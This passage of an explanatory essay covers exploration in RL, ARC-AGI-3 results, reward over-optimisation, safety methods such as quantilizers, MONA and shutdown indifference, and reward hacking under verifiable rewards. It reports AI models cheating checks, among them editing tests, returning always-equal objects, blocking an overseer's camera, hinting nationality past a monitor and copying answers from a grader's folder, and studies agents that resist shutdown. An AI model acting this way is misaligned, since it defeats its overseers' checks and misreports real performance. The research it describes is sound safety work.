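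The trained agents averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. When the researchers sorted situations by room, position, level and keys instead of by coarse images, the average rose to 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. They also simulated a robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. A standard RL algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves.

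These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they help to show whether pursuing an objective is itself the problem. Go-Explore's agents became far more capable even though the score influenced which paths it kept and its second stage trained them solely to maximise that score. This suggests that pursuing an objective is not itself the problem. Novelty search gave up only the measure of progress and still used the goal to decide when to stop. The experiments therefore show that a learner does badly when a misleading measure of progress is its only guide to where to look next, which is a much narrower claim than the rigidity answer.

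The method is limited in practice because restoring a saved state requires a simulator. A household robot can't reload the moment before it broke a vase. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version in which a trained policy guides the agent back to a saved state, but the agent still has to get there safely.

### Games that state no goal

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can at least see from its score when it has done something right. Players get much less help in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, and the only sign of success is that the next level appears. In one game, the player has to work out that moving over certain objects changes the shape of a key, and that the key must match a door. A language model is told in its prompt that its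 goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

The foundation ran a preview contest in the summer of 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winner was StochasticGoose, a small network that scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. It used RL to learn which actions would change the picture, and tried those more often. In one game, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned what it could click. The best entry built on a language model completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, because the scoring also rewards using few actions.

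StochasticGoose won by trying many actions rather than by understanding the games. It took 255,964 actions in all, or about 14,000 for each level it completed. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) found that an agent acting at random solved six levels of the contest's hidden games, one more than that language model entry, within 4,000 actions per game. Their own program did no learning. It recorded every screen it reached and headed for the nearest untried action, much as Go-Explore does, and typically solved 16 hidden levels in a full-length run.

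The foundation then redesigned the test to defeat this approach. For the March 2026 launch, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits how much one lucky shortcut can raise the total. The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok-4.20 at 0.10%.

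When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. It dropped the games that fewer people finished. The human figure in the formula is roughly the median for people who completed that level. So the test compares AI with people who succeeded, and a typical person would not finish every game.

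### Why broad knowledge wasn't enough

The models that failed at launch had far more prior knowledge than StochasticGoose. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two slightly newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what an action did, such as rotating an object, without working out how that would help them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

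Winning a level could also strengthen a mistaken theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. Reaching the second level was a single reward, and it reinforced that theory. The second level required pushing objects, but the model kept acting on the same theory and never recovered.

Some of the difficulty came from the test's setup. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. A person in the same position would forget everything after each move except what they had written down. OpenAI ran the model in its own setup, which kept the reasoning, and argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model. The foundation replied that a standard setup makes the comparison fair.

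It has since reported both kinds of result. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter setup, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for different amounts of reasoning:

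| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each row shows results for a single model, so differences in training can't explain the gap between the columns. Most of the gap must come from what the model could remember from one move to the next. Astra did better on the lowest setting with its memory intact than on the highest setting without it.

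In the Provider Adapter setup, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The people in the baseline were also seeing the games for the first time and had no special training. But Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they finished.

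### The planners that Astra wrote

Astra kept track of unfamiliar games by writing notes, some in a shorthand it invented. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan to adjust two mechanisms, identified by colour number, in the order listed. Other notes recorded the rules it had inferred, the positions of objects and the squares that worked as buttons.

The foundation also ran Astra in a setup from *PRO-LONG* (2026), which gives a coding agent a log of its past play. Astra could run its own programs in this setup, and it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program that searched for routes. It then added one for combat, one that predicted where patrols would move, and one that compared predictions with what happened on screen.

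This removes one of the main limits on planners, the need for a person to describe the problem. Astra worked out the rules and the goal, wrote them as code and searched for a solution. The search program inside such a tool may pursue its goal as rigidly as any route finder, but the system that wrote it can replace that goal when the evidence changes. The foundation saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the restricted environment where it ran its code. That is mildly reassuring, though these games, like the blocks world, contained nothing to damage.

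Writing a simulator may not be essential either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents that had to maintain a working model of each game in code with agents that only had to describe it in words. All of them could write small programs. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, moving to a stronger model often helped more than changing the method. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agents that kept a written description finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Agents that also checked a coded model against past observations did better still, and succeeded with less reasoning. The tests used the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones and came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have seen them in training.

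Other companies soon caught up. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models released that autumn remained far behind, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. Even builders of small systems have changed their approach. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the top three entries in its June contest all used small open language models. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won first place after replacing its RL network with a language model that wrote code. The team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse.

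### Choosing what to aim for

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover a goal that the game has already set. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a potion-brewing game with no set goal. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to attempt and then picked either two or four ingredients in order. The game showed only whether the recipe had worked. Some of the longer recipes built on shorter ones.

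The players then took a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. Nobody had offered to pay them for learning the recipes.

People got 40% of their attempts right while learning and 64% right on the six familiar potions in the test. They explored gradually, then often practised the recipes in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during learning but did much worse in the test, because they had kept brewing potions they already knew how to make.

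Suppose a player tries to make only one two-ingredient potion. There are 12 possible recipes, so it finds the right one by the twelfth turn. If it brews that potion for the rest of the game, it succeeds on at least 133 of 144 turns, or 92%. In the test, it knows only one of the six recipes, so it scores 17% plus any lucky guesses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, as did Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring almost perfectly on the familiar potions and nearly as well as people on the new ones. Its choices were also closer to people's.

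Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated brewing as a form of reward hacking. That seems a little harsh, since nobody had told the models to learn every recipe, and repeating a success is sensible for a player that values only successes. Still, the result shows that these models often treated the feedback as a goal, whereas people used it to learn. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the drop in test scores for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but telling models to act like human participants made little difference. The main experiment used models from 2025, with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, so we can't infer from it how Astra would choose.

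### Reward or lack of knowledge?

The weakness most clearly tied to learning from a single reward is settling too early on whatever scores well. The maze robots did this when the score led them into a dead end, and so did Opus 4.7 when a lucky win seemed to confirm its false theory. GPT-5 had far more knowledge than any maze robot but still kept brewing the same potion. However, researchers didn't vary how these language models were trained, so the similarity doesn't prove that reward training caused their behaviour. Go-Explore and Gemini 2.5 Pro also avoided settling too early while receiving the same kind of feedback.

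Starting with almost no knowledge better explains the need for thousands of attempts. StochasticGoose had to discover by trial and error that some shapes respond to clicks, which a person guesses at once. Astra already knew a lot about objects, games and programming, and could test a theory in a few moves. Knowledge alone wasn't enough, as the scores at launch show. A model also had to remember its evidence and give up a theory that didn't fit.

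The old RL agents therefore seem to have struggled with unfamiliar tasks more because they knew and remembered so little than because they pursued one goal. A stricter test would repeat the warehouse comparison between imitation and reward in unfamiliar games, with the same memory for both networks. If only the reward-trained network got stuck, the reward would be the cause.

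## Maximising an imperfect measure and the cost of restraint

Tian and colleagues' planner did worse when it searched for longer because its model of the world contained errors. A system with a perfect model of the world can fail in much the same way if its score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to score well on a program that predicts how customers will rate an answer. The program learned from answers of 50 to 300 words, where longer answers were usually better, so it scores longer answers higher. Early in training, the chatbot stops giving curt replies and customers are happier. Later, it gets its highest predicted ratings yet by writing 2,000 words on how to reset a password.

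Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming for it. Over-optimisation is the stage at which optimising the measure further makes the true result worse.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss four ways in which a proxy can fail under pressure. The mildest is random error. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve, then

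true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When error and quality have equal variance, answers that score 4 points above average are only 2 points better, because the other 2 points are luck. When the error has three times the variance of the quality, they are 1 point better. The gain shrinks but never becomes a loss, so this kind of noise can't explain a falling true score.

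A proxy can also reward something that merely accompanies quality, such as length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues blame the fall itself mainly on training that pushes the system to extremes beyond the examples the proxy learned from, as with the 2,000-word answer. A capable system might also manipulate the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), these failures tend to appear one after another as pressure increases, starting with random error and ending with manipulation.

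### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges, who would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the large one would score higher. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one, whose scores they treated as the truth.

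The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model has moved from its starting point. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. If the starting model answers yes and no equally often and the new one answers yes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, or 0.61 in this example.

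The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 4 gives d = 0.8 and the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.2. The true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the true score rises at first and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Here is the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.1:

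| Distance d | Initial trend (αd) | Loss (βd²) | True gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = 5, where the gain peaks at 2.5. At d = 10, the model is no better than it was at the start, although its proxy score has kept rising. A better proxy with β = 0.05 would move the peak to d = 10 and double the maximum gain to 5.

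These values only illustrate the shape, because best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

For RL, the fitted curve is R = d(α − β ln d). It peaks at 37% of the distance at which the gain disappears, compared with 50% for best-of-n, so the decline is more drawn out. RL also moved models much farther for the same improvement, so equal distances don't mean equal optimisation pressure across the two methods.

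Larger reward models and more data both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The larger language model gained less from the training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's. The more capable model therefore didn't over-optimise sooner, though the team tried only two sizes.

### What later research confirmed and revised

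The pattern has held up well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as recurring in training on human feedback, with the training reward continuing to rise while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on preferences between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, the obvious remedy for the chatbot above, didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

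Other remedies help more. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, report that combining several reward models substantially reduces over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it, but each round brings a smaller improvement. They also cite a result that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n, select among a finished model's answers.

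Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true score that each could produce. When the comparisons contained no errors, a curve based on √ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation, though one based on ln M did almost as well.

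More data moves the peak only slowly. The formula implies that ten times as much data lets a developer increase K by only about 2.3 (ln 10). If the gain is proportional to √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, such as from 1,000 to a trillion. Both experiments also used a reward model in place of people, so neither could detect the gap between what people prefer in a comparison and what is good for them.

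### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Since the trouble starts far from the starting model, developers often charge for distance. Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − λ × KL divergence

and a larger λ keeps the model closer to home. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have proxy rewards of 1 and 0. With λ = 1, the model gives the first answer 73% of the time, and with λ = 0.2 it does so 99% of the time.

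Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like ending training early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not change the true score at that distance. On the curve above, a penalty that stopped the model at d = 3 would give up 0.4 of the possible gain of 2.5, but would prevent the model from losing the entire gain by d = 10. The team cautioned that other training settings might give a different result.

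The loss from restraint is clearer when the score is exactly right. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where true rewards follow a bell curve, the gain can't exceed σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and K is the divergence. A divergence of 8 allows a gain of at most 4 standard deviations, and a divergence of 2 allows at most 2. A developer who cuts the allowed divergence to a quarter therefore halves the largest gain possible even with a perfect score.

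### Bonuses for randomness

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for making unpredictable choices. Entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each action. It is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and 0.69 for one that chooses between two actions by flipping a coin. The agent maximises its expected reward plus τ × H, so it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(value/τ).

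At the maze junction, where turning right was worth 8 and turning left 5, an agent with τ = 1 turns right 95% of the time and earns 7.86 on average. With τ = 3, it turns right 73% of the time and earns 7.19. While the agent's values are correct, the bonus therefore lowers its average by up to 0.81 points compared with always turning right. If someone then blocks the right-hand corridor and a detour reduces the value of turning right to 2, the agent with τ = 3 averages 2.8 points. An agent that always turns right gets 2 and never discovers that turning left is now better.

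Developers use these bonuses mainly to keep a learner exploring, because RL tends to remove variety. Wang and colleagues describe research that separated the effect of rewarding correct answers from that of penalising wrong ones. Rewards made every answer the model hadn't tried less likely, including reasonable ones, while penalties preserved more variety.

An entropy bonus is mathematically the same as a penalty for diverging from a starting model that picks every action equally often. This makes it a poor safeguard on its own. A penalty for diverging from a model that imitates people discourages actions that people rarely take, whereas an entropy bonus makes an agent try them more often.

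### Quantilizers

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise limit. Her quantilizer requires a base distribution of actions that are safe on average, such as records of what competent people do. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how common each was in the base distribution.

The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) caps each option's probability at its base probability divided by q. If harm is never negative, it follows that

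expected harm ≤ expected harm under the base distribution / q

Suppose clerks handle 1 in 10,000 invoices in a way that loses the firm £1 million, so the expected loss per invoice is £100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected loss of at most £10,000 per invoice, however wrong the proxy is about that action. If that action had the highest proxy score, a maximiser would choose it every time and lose the full £1 million.

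When the proxy is correct, this caution loses a lot of value. If the value of actions follows a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.7. The single best of a million is typically 4.9 above. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind plan, predicts that general limits on optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict good planning along with bad.

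Best-of-n gives some idea of how quantilizers would do in practice, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was before selection, and so obeys the same bound with n in place of 1/q. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score eventually fell as n rose, so with those proxies a moderate n was safer and better than a large one.

Someone still has to supply the base distribution and choose q. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap in which one is rotten, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilising to RL agents whose observed reward may be wrong, and leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that applies q = 0.1 to each of five steps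 can make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

### Training that looks one step ahead

Developers can also limit how far into the future a model is trained to pursue reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, targets cheating that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary RL trains a model to maximise the total reward over the whole run, whereas MONA trains it to maximise only the current step's reward. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the action's results.

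In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose the rewards are 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.6 for the program that follows, or 0.8 for trivial tests and 1 for the program. Ordinary RL adds the two rewards, so it favours the trivial tests by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, so it favours the thorough ones by 0.9 to 0.8.

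The real models behaved this way. The model trained with ordinary RL earned a higher measured reward by writing tests that were easy to pass, but its programs did badly on high-quality held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, even though both methods used the same feedback.

In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to hint at it through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions scored higher than should have been possible without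 knowing nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without that information, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its results.

In a third test, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so it could score with both. Agents that looked only one step ahead didn't cheat, but they also failed at the task when the overseer's estimates were very inaccurate. In that case, agents that looked somewhat further ahead performed well without cheating.

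MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected outputs. It also rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating was still fairly easy to detect and correct.

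### Indifference to shutdown

Thornley's proposal to train agents with no preference about when they are shut down restricts only one kind of goal pursuit. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for this purpose, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested it on larger networks. The agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button to delay its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs. In run i, the reward for a coin of value c is

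λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *a* is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant *λ* is between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that collects as many coins as possible earns 1 on its first run. On the second, it earns 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. Because it can't remember which length it chose before, its best policy is to choose between the two at random and then collect as many coins as it can in the time it has.

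Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collected, given the length of its run. On new grids, indifferent agents scored 0.742 with each of two RL algorithms, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.667 and 0.635. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. The researchers therefore suspect that random choices kept the indifferent agents from learning those grids too specifically.

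But this measure leaves out the main drawback of indifference, which is that the model collects less value. In a version for language models, the ordinary model chose the longer run and the more valuable coin in all 1,000 tests. The indifferent model did so in 436 and took the less valuable coin in the rest. Both had a perfect usefulness score of 1. The two coins were worth about 48 and 40 on average, so the indifferent model collected roughly 9% less.

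Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the loss from indifference can grow without limit. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that always extends its run gets 100, while an indifferent one averages 50.5. If the long run offers 1,000 coins, the loss is about 500. But when there are two equally likely lengths, the loss can't exceed half of what the agent that always extends its run gets.

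Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They chose their measure because an agent that prefers longer runs has a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that outside such simple grids, an indifferent agent would behave as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down. It would work normally on a long project, but it wouldn't give up anything to keep itself running until the project was finished.

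*Towards shutdownable agents*, a newer account of the same research, tests this with choices where delaying shutdown always raises the expected score but lowers the score for a run of any given length. After training, the average probability of choosing the delay fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for the Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the Llama model. The training made the models give up expected points, as the researchers intended. Its effect on Llama went too far, making the model less likely to delay shutdown even when the delay would have raised its score for every run length.

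### When restraint makes a system weaker

Restraint can have three different effects, depending on what the score leaves out:

| What the score leaves out | Example | Harder pursuit | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the designer needs for the task | A program's tests that miss most of the problem | Helps, then makes the product worse | Improves true performance beyond the peak |
| Nothing | Winning at chess | Keeps helping | Costs performance |
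| Harm that doesn't reduce success at the task | Nationality in the loan decisions | Raises success and harm together | Costs performance but reduces harm |

The rigidity answer is right about the first row. A system that relentlessly pursues a poor measure ends up weaker, and its designer has a practical reason to hold it back. But the weakness comes from pressure combined with a poor measure. With a better measure, the peak comes at a higher level of pressure, so a system can become more single-minded and more capable at the same time. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs is close to a perfect measure, and training against it can go very far before the true result suffers. A predicted rating for advice about a divorce is a much less reliable measure.

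The last row is the most worrying for safety, because no drop in performance warns of the problem. The loan model that used nationality while evading the monitor made more accurate decisions than the one that followed the rule. A bank that looked only at accuracy and the monitor's reports would have chosen the wrong model.

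## Reinforcement learning in language models and the exploitation of rewards

Few measures are as reliable as a proof checker. Developers who train language models by RL mostly use simpler automatic checks, such as comparing a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or running a program against a set of tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lets researchers test whether ability and indifference rise together.

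Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe a common version called GRPO, which has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program works out each answer's advantage, which compares its score with the rest of the group.
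4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

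The score depends only on the result, so training makes everything in a passing answer more likely, including a mistake that happened to cancel out or a trick that let a bad program pass the tests.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. To test this, they let a model attempt each problem k times and record pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

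In this invented example, RL makes a model much better at problem A and slightly worse at problem B:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | Over 99% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model performs far better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model still solves only one.

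*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to their base models, the versions from before RL, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but that training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems it could solve.

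With hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a set of school-level problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge far more answers, and counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By this standard, their RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model all the way to 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming results, though, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

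Later studies support parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 problems that a small model got wrong before a short period of RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) finds that standard RL lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't.

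These losses are some of the best evidence for the rigidity answer, which predicts that a model will lose range as it becomes more single-minded. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation, modelling training as a choice among strategies that each apply to many problems. It proves that once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. Suppose a model solves some geometry problems with coordinates and others by drawing an extra line. If coordinates work more often, training makes the model favour them, and it becomes less likely to solve the few problems that need an extra line.

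However, the loss may depend on which problems developers choose for training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* attributes it to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Training only on the problems the model solved least often raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise treats a crossover as a sign that training has moved success from some problems to others, rather than as proof of a fixed limit.

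### Why long tasks are different

The evidence for new ability is stronger when a model acts over many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes an RL-trained agent for knowledge tasks whose best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) covers several small models and three RL methods, and reports that the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

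Gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task, which may account for much of the difference. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A base model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. If RL raises this to 98% per step, the model finishes 67% of the time. With 100 steps, the trained model still succeeds 13% of the time, but the base model succeeds about once in 5 billion attempts, so no realistic number of attempts would let it catch up. On long tasks, RL can therefore give a model what is in practice a new ability, even if it only makes the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

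RL can also teach a model to combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 1, 3, 5 and 7 make 24 as (7 + 5) × (3 − 1). The trained models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and new arrangements of brackets, but they remained weak at arrangements like 7 − (5 − (3 − 1)), where each operation sits inside the right-hand side of the one before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that RL in stages took a model to a 100% pass rate on one family of artificial puzzles.

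Most of these experiments used small models, and outsiders can rarely test the base versions of leading ones. But the abilities of the newest agents fit the pattern. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, and do much worse when a task needs strategic judgement or an understanding of an adversary. This kind of training also depends on easy verification. Together with the two conjectures that language models had disproved by July 2026, this evidence makes it hard to maintain that RL only slightly improves on what models learn by imitation. How much RL contributed to any particular result is still unclear.

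### When the check has a loophole

Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, as long as correct reasoning passes the check more often than incorrect reasoning does. A loophole can reverse that condition. Suppose one in ten attempts at a programming task edits the test file and always passes, while the rest are genuine and pass 40% of the time. The average score is 0.46. An attempt that edits the tests gets an advantage of 1.08, while genuine attempts average −0.12, so training will make cheating more common.

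In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) created this situation on purpose. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to measure whether the programs worked.

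The programs' pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% about 100 steps into training, then fell to 12%, much like the true scores in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the programs cheated.

The researchers also asked the model throughout training whether given programs were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and how an incorrect program might pass. Its answers to all three questions improved before cheating became common. In one sorting task, the model sorted the list properly at step 20. At step 40 it returned the special object, apparently believing this was a valid solution. By step 140 it wrote that the object didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it.

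### Comparing models before and after RL

Released models are harder to compare because developers change many things at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 of them on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Every task had a proper solution, but the setup also offered shortcuts. One task was to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps when done properly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a folder belonging to the grading program and copied the answers from it in two steps.

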